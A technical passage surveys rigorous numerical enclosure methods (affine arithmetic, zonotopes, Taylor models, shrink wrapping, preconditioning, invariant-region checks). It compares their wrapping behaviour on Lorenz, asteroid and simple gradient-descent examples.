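Rotated boxes still have only as many edge directions as there are variables. Affine arithmetic removes this limit by writing each uncertain quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns ε₁, ε₂, …, each between −1 and 1. If θ = ε₁, then θ − 0.1θ = 0.9ε₁, and the dependency problem disappears because both terms are written using the same unknown.

In the two-weight model with a disputed target, the target at the first update is 1 − 0.1ε₁, and both weights become 1 − 0.01ε₁. The enclosure is a diagonal line segment, so it keeps the constraint x = y. At the second update, each weight is about 1 − 0.008ε₁ − 0.01ε₂. Each update shrinks the earlier terms by a fifth, so to first order the spread never exceeds 0.05 on either side. The box's spread had passed 0.2 by the ninth update.

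Products break this pattern. Multiplying 1 + 0.2ε₁ by 1 + 0.2ε₂ leaves a term 0.04ε₁ε₂, which the program replaces with 0.04ε₃. The resulting range, [0.56, 1.44], is looser than the [0.64, 1.44] that plain intervals give, but the result keeps its dependence on ε₁ and ε₂ for later steps. In the two-weight model, these replacement terms add about 0.001 per update once the spread reaches 0.05. They accumulate because the update doesn't shrink deviations along the curve xy = 1. Rump and Kashiwagi (2015), in *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic*, also report both advantages and weaknesses in their computational examples.

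The set of points that such expressions describe is a zonotope, a centrally symmetric polytope formed by sweeping a point along one line segment after another. A linear map sends each segment to another segment, and adding two zonotopes combines their lists of segments. Both operations are exact, so zonotopes cause no wrapping for linear updates with uncertain inputs.

The drawback is that the list of segments keeps growing. With d variables, every step can add d new segments, so there can be (n + 1)d after n steps. Each step has to transform the whole list, so the total work grows with the square of the run's length. Kühn concludes that the unreduced version is usable only for a small number of steps. Any practical program has to replace some segments with a box that contains them, which brings back some wrapping.

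The overestimate then depends on which segments are replaced. Kühn points out that if the smallest group is always merged, then with two groups each gets boxed every second step on average, and the overestimate is exponential again. Kühn's "cascade" instead puts each new error into a small group and boxes only that group until it outgrows the large one. If every step adds an error of size 1 and the map changes nothing, the large group needs boxing less and less often, at steps 3, 7, 15 and 31.

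With m groups, the overestimate after n steps grows no faster than exp(c·n^(1/m)) for some constant c, provided that the real system does not amplify errors without limit. For n = 10,000 and m = 4, n^(1/m) is 10, whereas the exponent for ordinary boxes would contain 10,000. Kühn considers 3 to 15 groups typical. However, the proof takes the size of the new errors as given, and in a nonlinear system those errors grow with the enclosure.

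*Algorithm for rigorous integration of Delay Differential Equations* (Szczelina and Zgliczyński, 2018) applies Lohner's simpler method for protecting part of the information to equations whose present rate of change depends on past values. The program carries the starting uncertainty as a matrix times the original box, never wraps it again, and encloses only the later errors separately. Szczelina and Zgliczyński found that plain boxes did as well as the QR method for those later errors, which puzzled them because it contradicted their experience with ordinary differential equations. A training run usually starts from exactly known weights, so all its uncertainty enters later and there is no starting uncertainty for this method to protect.

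### Tests in 10 and 100 dimensions

Revol tested these ideas on random matrices for which the real iteration converges but the boxes diverge. For each dimension, Revol used four kinds of matrix, with condition numbers of about 10² or 10¹⁰ and entries either of similar size or spread over ten orders of magnitude. Revol tried ordinary boxes, Lohner's method and three sets of fixed coordinates, one from a QR factorisation of A and two from its singular value decomposition (SVD). The SVD factors a matrix into a rotation, a stretching along the axes and another rotation.

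| Method | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed QR or SVD coordinates | Diverged after some 30 to 50 steps | One factorisation in total |
| Lohner's QR method | Diverged after some 30 to 50 steps | One factorisation per step |
| Affine arithmetic | Held in dimension 10, eventually failed in dimension 100 | Hundreds of times higher in dimension 10 |
| Several steps bounded at once | Converged | Low |

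The SVD coordinates worked well on badly scaled matrices. On other matrices, either ordinary boxes or Lohner's method did better, so the added complexity did not always help, even before all the methods diverged.

According to the Nedialkov–Jackson bound, Lohner's method should have done better. One possible reason it didn't is that the bound did not apply, since random nonsymmetric matrices usually have complex pairs of eigenvalues, for which the theory is much weaker. The lack of the column sorting that Lohner recommends does not seem to be the cause, since sorting made no difference in very preliminary experiments by Revol.

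High dimension can also delay the guaranteed contraction. Suppose that in a problem with 100 variables, each R has 0.9 on the diagonal, and the entries just above the diagonal are all 0.5 at one step and all −0.5 at the next. Every eigenvalue is 0.9. Over the first 50 steps, the true width in the first coordinate grows by a factor of 4.3, but the computed width grows by a factor of 1.4 per step, or about twenty million in total. The computed width does eventually shrink, but only hundreds of steps later, when the certificate has already lapsed.

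A third possibility lies in the algorithm itself. Nedialkov and Jackson factor AQₙ at each step, as in the procedure above, while Revol's paper prints a recursion that factors RₙQₙ. The two are closely related, but each matrix from the printed recursion describes only the latest small rotation, and Lohner's coordinates come from multiplying all of these matrices together. The paper's formula for the next box uses each matrix on its own. When the eigenvalues have distinct magnitudes, the small rotations approach the identity, apart from changes of sign, and the coordinates return to the original axes. The enclosure remains sound, but its widths eventually grow as fast as those of ordinary boxes. If the program followed the printed formula, its divergence is weak evidence against Lohner's method.

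### Bounding several linear steps at once

The cheapest successful method in Revol's comparison keeps the ordinary box but draws it less often. It computes the matrix Aᵏ, chooses k so that the spectral radius of |Aᵏ| is below 1, and applies k steps as one:

xₙ₊ₖ = Aᵏxₙ + b + Ab + … + Aᵏ⁻¹b.

Positive and negative effects can then cancel within each block of k steps. If the actual iteration converges, Aᵏ tends to zero, so a suitable k exists.

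The momentum matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−0.9, 1.8) makes a good test, because single steps widened its box to about 10¹⁷⁰ after 500 updates. Its tenth power is, to three places,

A¹⁰ = [[−0.454, −0.149], [0.134, −0.723]].

With each entry replaced by its absolute value, this matrix has a spectral radius of 0.784. Ten is the smallest number of steps for which this radius is below 1.

| Steps bounded together | Spectral radius of \|Aᵏ\| | Equivalent factor per step |
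|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.208 | 2.208 |
| 4 | 4.80 | 1.480 |
| 8 | 2.30 | 1.110 |
| 9 | 1.26 | 1.026 |
| 10 | 0.784 | 0.976 |
| 11 | 1.51 | 1.038 |
| 14 | 2.89 | 1.079 |
| 20 | 0.575 | 0.973 |

With the filter's uncertain inputs included, the ten-step box settles at a width of about 1.2 for the latest value, compared with a true width below 0.6. The earlier bound was useless after a few dozen updates, but this one stays within a factor of about two of the true width indefinitely, without a new shape or a factorisation.

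The rotation explains why k = 10 works and k = 11 doesn't. Each update turns the set by about 18.4 degrees, so ten updates turn it by about 184 degrees. That is close to half a revolution, after which a box lines up with its original position. An eleventh update leaves it tilted again. From 35 steps on, every choice of k works, because the contraction is then strong enough to outweigh the wrapping at any angle.

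The right k therefore depends on the curvature. If ac were 0.2 instead of 0.1, each update would turn the set by about 26 degrees, and half a revolution would take about seven updates. A model with many weights has many curvatures at once, and no single k suits them all. The only option is then to wait for the contraction, which takes a very long time in directions that barely contract.

The method also requires the exact linear map. In training, the matrix changes from batch to batch, but that alone would only replace Aᵏ with a product of k known matrices. In a neural network, the matrix also depends on the uncertain weights, so each factor is a matrix of intervals, and multiplying such matrices adds overestimation. In preliminary experiments with the other methods, Revol gave the entries of A a relative uncertainty of one part in a thousand. In fewer than five steps, the widths were several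 million times larger than with the exact matrix.

Multiplying the matrices in a careful order can reduce this damage. Kühn describes an existing method that multiplies the matrices in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, and so on. When the uncertainty is very narrow, the overestimate then grows only polynomially with the number of steps. The method works poorly for enclosures with a radius above about 10⁻⁷. That limit is far below the ±0.01 that a single update produced in the two-weight model.

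## What do Taylor models add, and what do they cost?

Affine arithmetic keeps only linear terms, so it loses products of unknowns such as ε₁ε₂. A Taylor model keeps them by using a polynomial in the initial uncertainties, plus a small interval, called the remainder, that provably contains everything the polynomial leaves out.

Neumaier (2002), in *Taylor forms*, credits the idea of Taylor models to Lanford, around 1980. Martin Berz, Kyoko Makino and Jens Hoefkens developed it independently and popularised it from 1996. Their software, COSY INFINITY, was built for particle beam physics.

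### Arithmetic with a polynomial and a remainder

Let f be a function on a box D. A Taylor model of degree n for f is a polynomial P of degree at most n and an interval I such that f(x) lies in P(x) + I for every x in D. Makino and Berz, in *Recent Advances in the Validated Integration of ODEs*, give the rules. To add two models, add the polynomials and add the remainders. To multiply them, keep the terms of P₁P₂ up to degree n. The new remainder is

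B(dropped terms) + B(P₁)·I₂ + B(P₂)·I₁ + I₁·I₂,

where B(·) is an interval containing all the values of a polynomial on D.

Let x lie in [−0.1, 0.1], and take two models of degree 1:

U = 1 + x + [−0.01, 0.01] and V = 1 − x + [−0.01, 0.01].

The x terms cancel in the sum, which is 2 + [−0.02, 0.02]. Plain intervals would put both U and V in [0.89, 1.11] and their sum in [1.78, 2.22]. For the product, the polynomials multiply to 1 − x². The −x² term has degree 2, so it goes into the remainder as [−0.01, 0]. Multiplying each polynomial by the other factor's remainder adds [−0.011, 0.011] each time, and multiplying the two remainders adds [−0.0001, 0.0001]. The product is 1 + [−0.0321, 0.0221], compared with [0.792, 1.232] from plain intervals.

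Taylor models help most when terms cancel. Neumaier's example is 1/(1 + x) + 1/(1 − x) − 2/(1 − x²), which equals zero for every x. For x in [−0.1, 0.1], plain intervals give about [−0.20, 0.22], while a Taylor model of degree 9 gives about ±2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Without such cancellation, Neumaier finds the gain over a centred form slight and not worth the extra computation. Raising the degree can also make the bounds worse, as it does for 1/(1 + x + 100x²) on the same interval, because the Taylor series diverges at the end points. The function stays between 0.476 and 1.003 on that interval, and plain intervals give [0.476, 1.111].

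### One step along a differential equation

A gradient update is already a formula, so a program can apply it to Taylor models directly, but it first has to turn a differential equation into a step. Neher and colleagues work through the pair u′ = v and v′ = u², with starting values u = 1 + a and v = −1 + b, where a and b lie in [−0.05, 0.05].

A solution at time τ equals its starting value plus the integral of its rate of change up to τ. The Picard operator takes any guessed path and computes the right-hand side of this equation from it, so the true solution is the path that the operator leaves unchanged. Starting from the constant guess, one application gives

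u = 1 + a − τ + bτ and v = −1 + b + τ + 2aτ + a²τ.

After two more applications, with terms above degree 3 dropped, the polynomial for u is

1 + a − τ + bτ + ½τ² + aτ² − ⅓τ³.

This is still only an approximation. To make it rigorous, the program guesses a remainder interval for each variable and applies the Picard operator to every path within those intervals of the polynomials. If all the results lie within the same intervals, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true solutions do too. If they don't, the program widens the intervals or shortens the step. For a step of 0.1, Neher and colleagues found that [−0.000051, 0.000079] works for u and [−0.000176, 0.000161] for v. At the end of the step,

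u = 0.9047 + 1.01a + 0.1b + [−0.000051, 0.000079].

The polynomial part of u spans 0.111 and the remainder only 0.00013. The next step starts from this whole expression, so the program still tracks which final values belong to which starting values.

### What the polynomial preserves and the remainder loses

Suppose the adversary in the two-weight model must choose one shift c of the target, between −0.1 and 0.1, and keep it for the whole run. Boxes don't record that c stays the same, so their certificate still lapses at the ninth update. With Taylor models of degree 2, each weight is exactly 1 + 0.1c after the first update and 1 + 0.18c + 0.007c², with a remainder of ±10⁻⁷, after the second. After the ninth, it is about 1 + 0.433c − 0.012c², with a remainder below 0.0001, while the box extends from 0.758 to 1.229.

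A Taylor model's polynomial is never enclosed in a box, so it causes no wrapping. It can also describe nonconvex sets, such as a crescent. Boxes, parallelepipeds and zonotopes are all convex, so any of them that encloses a crescent must also include its hollow.

But the remainder is an ordinary interval, so it still grows. In the two-weight model, each update multiplies it by about 1.2 and adds the newly dropped terms. The degree-2 certificate therefore also lapses, at about the forty-fifth update. Each extra degree makes the dropped terms roughly ten times smaller and delays the lapse by about a dozen updates. If the adversary could choose a new shift at every update, each shift would need its own variable in the polynomial or have to go into the remainder.

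For linear updates, Neumaier proves that the remainder grows at least as fast as the chained boxes described earlier, at a rate set by the spectral radius of |A| instead of A. One of his examples follows a system near an unstable resting point, where the true errors double at each step. The matrix is

A = [[6.2, −3.8], [6.3, −3.7]],

and the spectral radius of |A| is 10. Rounding errors of 10⁻¹⁶ therefore produce a remainder of about 1 after some sixteen steps, when the true error is still around 10⁻¹¹.

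The developers, Makino and Berz, had claimed more in *Taylor Model Based Verified Integration for the Volterra Equations and the Lorenz System*, arguing that the solution set never has to be repackaged and "hence there is no wrapping effect". Neumaier calls a similar claim by Berz unfounded because it rested on no theory and very few examples. He accepts the narrower claim that Taylor models may drastically reduce the wrapping caused by nonlinearity. *Rigorous lower bounds for the domains of definition of extended generating functions* (2025), which applies the method, describes it as avoiding wrapping "to very high order", which is fair for the polynomial but not for the remainder.

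Higher precision helps only if rounding causes the growth. *Ten Digits on a Train* (2026) records an AI system's attempts to verify an eigenvalue. When the system raised the precision from 360 to 900 bits, the rounding part of the error shrank greatly, but the computation failed at the same point, with an enclosure radius still at 21.16. The system proposed carrying a linear polynomial with a separate remainder next.

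### Shrink wrapping

Makino and Berz devised two ways to keep the remainder small over long runs. The first, shrink wrapping, enlarges the polynomial part slightly until it covers the remainder, then sets the remainder to zero. The original theorem had a flaw, which *Shrink wrapping for Taylor models revisited* (Bünger, 2017) corrects. The version below is the simplest form of that correction. Suppose there are n variables, each scaled to run from −1 to 1.

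1. Subtract the constant term and multiply the model by the inverse of its linear part. The polynomial becomes x + g(x), where g contains only the nonlinear terms.
2. Find a number r such that the remainder, after the same multiplication, lies within ±r in every coordinate.
3. Choose t with nt < 1 and set q = 1 + r/(1 − nt). Check that no partial derivative of g exceeds t in size when the variables run from −q to q.
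4. In the original polynomial, replace x with qx and delete the remainder.

For x + 0.1x² with a remainder of ±0.01, t = 0.203 passes the check and gives q ≈ 1.013, so stretching the domain by 1.3% is enough.

Shrink wrapping enlarges the starting set but can tighten later bounds. Bünger explains why by squaring x + [−δ, δ], with x in [−1, 1]. For δ = 0.1, Taylor arithmetic gives the range [−0.21, 1.21], because it treats the remainders of the two factors as unrelated. After shrink wrapping, the model is 1.1x, and its square lies in [0, 1.21]. Bünger also notes that the evidence for shrink wrapping's efficiency is purely numerical, since nobody has published a full error analysis.

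Each step can enlarge the set by a tiny amount. For the near-Earth asteroid 1997 XF11, Makino and Berz report a typical q of about 1 + 10⁻⁷, so 100,000 such steps would enlarge the set by about 1%.

Shrink wrapping begins by inverting the linear part, so it fails in the same cases as the parallelepiped method, including gradient descent with unequal curvatures. Neumaier expects it to do well when the real parts of the eigenvalues of the Jacobian (the matrix of the system's rates of change) don't differ greatly, or when the system contracts so strongly that the excess disappears, though part of this is conjecture.

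Shrink wrapping also discards the link between each starting point and its result. Once q has stretched the domain, a value of x no longer identifies one original starting point, though the model still encloses all the possible results.

### Preconditioning

The second repair splits the model in two. The left model is a simple change of coordinates, and the right model describes the uncertainty in those coordinates. To get the actual values, one inserts the right model into the left. Neher and colleagues prove that a step of integration then acts only on the left model. In the version based on QR factorisation, each step works as follows:

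1. Apply the step to the left model.
2. Factor its new linear part into QR, as in Lohner's method.
3. Keep only the constant term and Q in the left model. Multiply everything else, including the nonlinear terms and the remainder, by the transpose of Q and move it into the right model.
4. Bound the range of the right model, rescale each of its coordinates to fit within [−1, 1], and multiply the scale factors into the left model.

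The rescaling matters because a Taylor model is valid only on its own domain. Neher and colleagues illustrate this with e raised to the power cos x. Their Taylor model for the exponential is valid for inputs up to about 0.69, but cos x reaches 1. Inserting the model for cos x into it anyway gives the interval [2.339, 2.662] at x = 0, which does not contain the true value, about 2.718.

For linear equations, this procedure carries the remainder forward exactly as Lohner's QR method carries its box, so it has the same strengths and limits. For nonlinear equations, it also keeps the curved terms. The benefit takes time to appear. After two steps of the example above, the preconditioned remainder for u was nearly three times as wide as the untreated one.

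Makino and Berz also use coordinates whose axes follow the orbit, with the first along the direction of motion and the second pointing roughly towards the sun. Bünger (2021) reviews and implements these variants in *Preconditioning of Taylor models, implementation and test cases*. Neher and colleagues considered the best choice of coordinates an open question.

Both repairs are in current use. *TERA* (2026), an open-source tool, uses shrink wrapping with Bünger's refinements. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) uses preconditioned Taylor models as a proof format. Each step includes the sets and bounds needed to confirm its Picard check, so a separate program can verify the steps one at a time.

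### Tests against AWA

Published comparisons usually test Taylor models against AWA, Lohner's own program. Neher and colleagues also ran COSY INFINITY in the linear tests from the previous section. The table gives the width of COSY INFINITY's bound on the first variable at time 100, starting from a width of 0.002.

| Behaviour of the solutions | No repair | Shrink wrapping | QR preconditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
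| Contraction at different rates | 7 × 10²² | 3 × 10¹¹¹ | 0.0017 |
| Rotation | 2 × 10³⁷ | 0.0030 | 0.0030 |
| Contraction and rotation | 2 × 10⁴⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 0.0027 |

AWA's QR method gave the same bounds as the last column, to every printed digit. So on linear problems the polynomials added nothing, and the tightness of the bounds depended on the coordinates. COSY needed fewer steps than AWA in the first test (122 against 216) but seven or eight times as many in the others, which Neher and colleagues attribute partly to their own poor choice of settings.

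Makino and Berz report that on three nonlinear systems, COSY's Taylor models produced usable enclosures for longer than AWA did. For u′ = v and v′ = u², with degree 18 and QR coordinates in both programs, AWA's enclosures began to blow up near time 2.8 and the program failed at 3.75, while COSY's were still usable at time 6. On the Volterra predator-prey equations, starting from a square with sides of 0.1, COSY kept the error near 10⁻¹⁰ for a full cycle, while AWA could not complete the cycle in about the same computing time. On the chaotic Lorenz equations, AWA broke down at about time 1.5 and COSY continued past 5.

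On orbit problems, Taylor models gave tighter bounds but took longer to compute. Neumaier summarises results from Hoefkens's dissertation, in which AWA could verify only one year of a simple Kepler problem, a single body orbiting the sun. COSY was four orders of magnitude more accurate on that problem but over 1,000 times slower. It also handled ten years of a much more complicated asteroid model. After Makino later tuned the settings of both programs, COSY's overestimation per revolution was about 1,000 times smaller than AWA's, and it used about 60 times the computing time. AWA managed about three revolutions. The tuned figures are the better guide to computing time, because the earlier gap in speed evidently depended a lot on the settings.

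Most of these nonlinear tests came from the developers, and the Volterra square in particular was large, which favours a method that can follow curved sets. Neumaier notes that as the starting set shrinks, a Taylor model reduces to centred interval arithmetic and loses this advantage. The same applies to a training run with exact starting weights and no uncertainty except rounding.

Neumaier also objected that the asteroid results could not be checked, because the published algorithm covered only a single step and the integrator was not public. The developers disclosed much of the missing detail in lectures in 2002, and he then thought a fully documented proof would probably follow soon. In response to the linear examples, Makino and Berz argue that results for linear systems are often not typical of nonlinear ones, where the real difficulty is representing the solution set. That is a fair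 defence of the polynomial part, but not of the remainder, which wraps in both cases. Their later work does address the remainder. Preconditioning removes the main weakness of shrink wrapping, and their paper *Defect-based ODE Solvers based on Taylor Model Methods* expresses even the error of a single step as a polynomial, to reduce the dependency problem there.

These comparisons leave one challenge unanswered. Neumaier proposed a two-variable system whose orbits stay bounded but pass close to an unstable resting point, and predicted that shrink wrapping would handle such systems badly. When Lohner ran AWA on it, the bounds stayed accurate to 0.01 for about 20 periods from one starting point, but for only about one period from a starting point much closer to the unstable resting point. Neumaier could not run Makino's integrator for comparison.

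### Counting coefficients

A polynomial of degree d in v variables has (v + d)!/(v!·d!) coefficients.

| Uncertain quantities | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 5 | Degree 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 21 | 66 |
| 10 | 11 | 66 | 3,003 | 184,756 |
| 100 | 101 | 5,151 | 96,560,646 | 4.7 × 10¹³ |

These figures are for one polynomial, and each weight needs its own. If all the weights of a 100-weight model are uncertain, the polynomials have about half a million coefficients in total at degree 2 and nearly ten billion at degree 5.

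Many coefficients may be zero, and a program can also set different degree limits for different variables. For a problem with ten starting values, Makino and Berz use degree 17 in time and degree 3 in the starting values. This requires 1,248 coefficients, while including all terms up to degree 17 would require over 21 million. AWA stores 396 numbers for the same problem because it records only linear dependence.

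For a given degree, the number of coefficients in each weight's polynomial depends on the number of uncertain quantities, which may be far smaller than the number of weights. In the example with one constant shift c, a degree-10 polynomial has 11 coefficients per weight, however many weights there are. Each weight also has its own remainder, and together the remainders form a box that wraps at each update unless the program tracks suitable coordinates for all the weights.

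### Algorithms that always finish

All the solvers described so far may stop without an answer when their bounds become too wide. Zhang and Yap's 2025 algorithm provably finishes with final bounds as narrow as the user requests, if every starting point has a solution up to the final time. It may shrink the set of starting points to reach that width. It uses neither Taylor models nor Lohner's rotating coordinates.

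Its main tool is the logarithmic norm μ, which limits how fast neighbouring solutions can separate. Over a time h, the distance between two solutions grows by a factor of at most e^(μh), and if μ is negative, they draw together. The program can then follow one approximate solution and surround it with a ball of radius

r·e^(μh) + δ,

where r is the starting radius and δ bounds the error of the approximation. A ball has no corners, which can be a great advantage. For the three correlated weights whose exact boxes grew by 6% per update, a ball would shrink by 2% per update as long as the program never turned it back into a box. The drawback is that the fastest-growing direction sets the rate for all of them. Zhang and Yap give the example x′ = 7x and y′ = y, where the ball grows at rate 7 in both directions.

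The algorithm can also go back to earlier steps instead of only moving forward. It stores the bounds for every step and extends the chain only when the latest bound is narrow enough. Otherwise, it divides the earlier steps into smaller ones and tightens their bounds in order.

*Taylor Tube Method for Validated IVP* (Zhang and Yap, 2026) improves the approximation at the centre of the ball. The 2025 version followed straight segments, as in Euler's method, and the new one follows a Taylor polynomial of higher degree. Zhang and Yap prove how short the steps must be for this curve to stay within δ of the true solution. A Taylor tube differs from a Taylor model in that its polynomial depends only on time and describes a single path, while the ball around it holds all the uncertainty about the starting point. The tube therefore avoids the large coefficient counts of Taylor models, but it can't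 match the shape of a bent set.

To describe such a set accurately, the 2026 program divides the starting box and covers the final set with many small boxes. On the Volterra equations, with a starting square of side 0.2, a final time of 2 and a tolerance of 0.01, it used 1,024 boxes and took 7.1 seconds, compared with 19.3 seconds without the tubes. Tubes also cut the time on the Lorenz equations from 1.75 to 0.27 seconds but made almost no difference on two of the five test systems.

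All five systems have two or three variables. The 1,024 boxes come from cutting each of two directions into 32 slices. Doing the same with ten variables would produce about 10¹⁵ boxes, far more than the 184,756 coefficients of a degree-10 polynomial in ten variables. Zhang and Yap suggest combining their method with Taylor models in future work.

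## How long have trajectories been followed with rigorous bounds?

The longest trajectories followed with rigorous bounds are asteroid orbits. Berz and Makino report in *Validated Integration of Asteroid Orbits* that Taylor models overestimate the set of possible orbits by only a few percent over periods of up to 100 years. On the Lorenz equations, a chaotic system with just three variables, the established library CAPD failed after 25 time units (Ishii, Yonezaki and Goldsztejn, *Monitoring Temporal Properties using Interval Analysis*, 2016).

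The table also includes two runs on the near-Earth asteroid Apophis from *NEO Encounter 2029* (Bernelli-Zazzera, Lavagna and colleagues, 2009), a study for the European Space Agency. Two more runs come from *Rigorous Reachability Analysis and Domain Decomposition of Taylor Models* (Berz and Makino, 2017). Every run except CAPD's used Taylor models.

| System | Variables | Starting uncertainty | Duration | Outcome |
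|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, detailed solar-system model | 6 | Set by observations | Up to 100 years | Overestimation of a few percent |
| Apophis, up to its 2029 flyby | 6 | ±15 km and ±1 cm/s on each axis | 9 years | On the order of 10,000 km across |
| Apophis, flyby only | 6 | What the nine years leave | 6 days | Completed, with one split |
| Lorenz equations, one starting point | 3 | Rounding only | 25 time units | Width blew up |
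| Lorenz equations, large box | 3 | 80 × 100 × 100 | 0.1 time units | Completed |
| Duffing equation (a driven, damped oscillator) | 2 | 4 × 4 | 3.14 time units | Completed, in 343 pieces |

### Why asteroids can be followed for years

The real uncertainty in an asteroid's position usually grows slowly, roughly in proportion to time. An asteroid that moves slightly faster than expected is on a larger orbit with a longer period, so it falls behind by about the same distance on every circuit. For Apophis, an error of 1 cm/s in its speed along the orbit adds up to about 9,000 km in nine years.

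Most of the width in the table's second row therefore reflects real spread in the trajectories. Bernelli-Zazzera and colleagues used polynomials of degree 20 in time and degree 6 in the starting values, with both shrink wrapping and QR preconditioning, and saw no significant inflation of the bounds before the flyby.

But the bounds apply only to the equations in the program. In one run, the program modeled the planets' motion with simple ellipses. After nine years, the predicted position was wrong by about 1.5 million km, and the enclosure missed the encounter with the Earth. A much more accurate model joined cubic curves end to end, but then the proof isn't guaranteed when an integration step crosses a joint. The nine-year run in the table used the cubic curves, so strictly speaking it isn't a complete proof.

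During the flyby, the Earth's gravity bends nearby trajectories much more than distant ones, and the program failed near the closest approach. A newer integrator completed the flyby, but it also needed the equations in a form that avoided repeatedly subtracting nearly equal numbers, for example with positions measured from the Earth's centre. The run took 1.8 hours for a small set of starting orbits and 9 hours for a larger set, which the program split in two just before the closest approach.

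This proves that Apophis cannot hit the Earth in 2029 in a simplified model containing only the Sun, the Earth and the asteroid. But the starting set came from a calculation without guaranteed bounds, and no single chain of rigorous bounds in the study covers both the nine years and the flyby.

The choice of coordinates matters for satellites too. *Verified Interval Orbit Propagation in Satellite Collision Avoidance* (Römgens, Mooij and Naeije) reduces overestimation by describing an orbit with quantities that would stay constant if the Earth's simple gravitational pull were the only force. The program then only has to track their slow changes.

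### The growth that no method can avoid

The Lorenz equations are

x′ = 10(y − x), y′ = x(28 − z) − y, z′ = xy − βz,

where the prime denotes the rate of change and β is usually 8/3. Ishii and colleagues used β = 2.5 and started from exactly (15, 15, 36). With double-precision numbers, the width of CAPD's enclosure blew up after 25 time units. They also show an ordinary solver going wrong on the same system, with nothing in its output to reveal the error.

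Part of this growth is unavoidable. If two trajectories start a small distance w apart and separate at an average rate λ, their distance after time t is about w·e^(λt). An enclosure that contains both cannot be narrower than that. For the Lorenz equations λ is about 0.9, so even a perfect method loses about 0.4 decimal digits per time unit.

| Starting width | Time until the width reaches 1 |
|---|---|
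| 10⁻³ | 8 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 15 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ (about double precision) | 41 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 256 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 2,558 |

These figures allow an estimate of how much real divergence and overestimation each contributed to CAPD's failure. In 25 time units, real divergence multiplies a small difference by about six billion. That uses up 33 of the 53 binary digits in a double-precision number, and overestimation probably accounts for most of the other 20. The estimate is rough because the rate of separation varies along a trajectory and because 0.9 is the usual figure for β = 8/3.

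If the starting point is known exactly, higher precision postpones the failure for as long as the user is willing to spend more computing time. Barrio, Dena and Tucker, in *A database of rigorous and high-precision periodic orbits of the Lorenz model*, computed starting points to 1,000 digits. But if the starting point comes from a measurement accurate to 10⁻³, extra digits don't help, because the trajectories that fit the measurement themselves spread out within about eight time units. Each further time unit requires a measurement about 2.5 times as accurate.

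### Computing first and proving afterwards

A program can recover much of the avoidable loss by computing the whole trajectory before proving anything about it, as van der Hoeven (2025), in *Certifying trajectories of dynamical systems*, proposes. The method works as follows:

1. Compute an approximate trajectory, along with matrices that describe how a small change at one point affects later points.
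2. Guess a small ball around each stored point.
3. Assuming the guesses are right, bound each step rigorously. Multiply the matrices pair by pair, as in the method that Kühn describes.
4. Check that each resulting enclosure lies inside the guessed ball. If they all do, induction from the starting point proves every guess correct. If not, revise the guesses and repeat.

Bounding steps one after another loses digits in proportion to the number of steps, whereas this method loses them in proportion to the logarithm of that number. If every step lost a hundredth of a digit, 10,000 steps would lose 100 digits, but the base-2 logarithm of 10,000 is only about 13. The method can also bound separate steps in parallel, because each bound starts from a guessed ball instead of the previous result.

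The real divergence remains, so if the system amplifies small differences by a factor κ, the computation needs at least log₂ κ binary digits to produce any useful answer. Van der Hoeven's method is also designed for a single trajectory at high precision. With a wide starting set, the matrices must be valid over large balls, and the nonlinearity that makes other methods fail becomes a problem again.

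### One check that covers every later step

Many questions can be answered without knowing the system's position at a particular time. A safety specification requires only that the system never leave an acceptable region, and checking a single step can be enough to prove this if the step maps some region into itself.

The two-weight model with a disputed target shows how much this can save. Both weights start at 1 and stay equal, so an update with target c, between 0.9 and 1.1, takes their common value x to

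x + 0.1x(c − x²).

When x is in the interval [0.94, 1.06], the derivative of the update with respect to x is between 0.75 and 0.85, so the result increases with x. It also increases with c, so we only need to check the two extremes. The largest possible result is about 1.058 and the smallest is about 0.942, both inside the interval. By induction, x never leaves the interval, and the product stays between 0.88 and 1.13 forever. Chained boxes lost their certificate for the same model at the ninth update.

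The check still needs reasonably tight bounds. Plain interval arithmetic gives [0.916, 1.083] for the result, which doesn't fit inside [0.94, 1.06]. But the bounds only have to be tight enough for one update, because the next update starts again from the same interval.

### Tucker's proof of the Lorenz attractor

Tucker (2002), in *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem*, used this idea to settle Edward Lorenz's conjecture, open since 1963, that his equations have a strange attractor. A strange attractor is a bounded set that draws in nearby trajectories but on which neighbouring trajectories separate. No single chain of enclosures could prove the conjecture, because it is about infinite time and the equations amplify every error.

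In his proof, Tucker considers only the moments when a trajectory crosses a chosen surface. *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor* describes this surface as a square with sides of length 12 in the plane z = 27, after a change of coordinates. The return map takes each point on the surface to the point where its trajectory next crosses the surface.

The program covers the relevant part of the surface with small rectangles and follows each one until it returns. It splits any piece that becomes too large and rounds interval endpoints outwards. If every piece lands inside the part already covered, no trajectory from there can escape. A typical return takes about three quarters of a time unit, in which small differences roughly double. The bounds therefore stay far from the point at which CAPD failed, and each return starts from a rectangle that the program chose.

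Trajectories that pass close to the origin need separate treatment, because the origin is a resting point and they can linger near it for an arbitrarily long time. Tucker bounds their motion there using normal form theory, which changes the coordinates so that the equations near the origin become almost linear and have nearly explicit solutions.

The proof also has to bound how the return map stretches distances, because a system can stay in a region without being chaotic. Tucker builds on an idealised model of the attractor from the 1970s. In that model, the return map contracts the surface along a family of curves, and all points on one curve have the same long-term behaviour. Treating each curve as a single point gives a map f from the interval [−1, 1] to itself, with a jump at 0. *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem* requires the slope of f to exceed √2 everywhere except at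 0. Neighbouring points then separate while staying in the interval, and almost every starting point has an orbit that comes arbitrarily close to every point of the interval.

Tucker also proves that the attractor survives small changes in the equations. This follows from strict inclusion, because returning pieces that land inside the region with a margin still land inside it after a slight change. The proof doesn't give the position of any particular trajectory at time 1,000.

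Chains of certified regions in training use the same induction, but they rely on projection to enforce the return, whereas Tucker had to prove that the system returns on its own.

### Periodic orbits

A trajectory that returns exactly to its starting point repeats forever, so bounding a single period settles its whole future. The difficulty is to prove an exact return with approximate arithmetic. One common tool is the interval Newton method, which Ishii and colleagues use to locate the moments when a condition starts or stops holding. For a function f and an interval X with midpoint m, it computes

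m − f(m)/f′(X),

where f′(X) is an interval containing every slope of f on X. If the result lies strictly inside X, then X contains exactly one solution of f(x) = 0.

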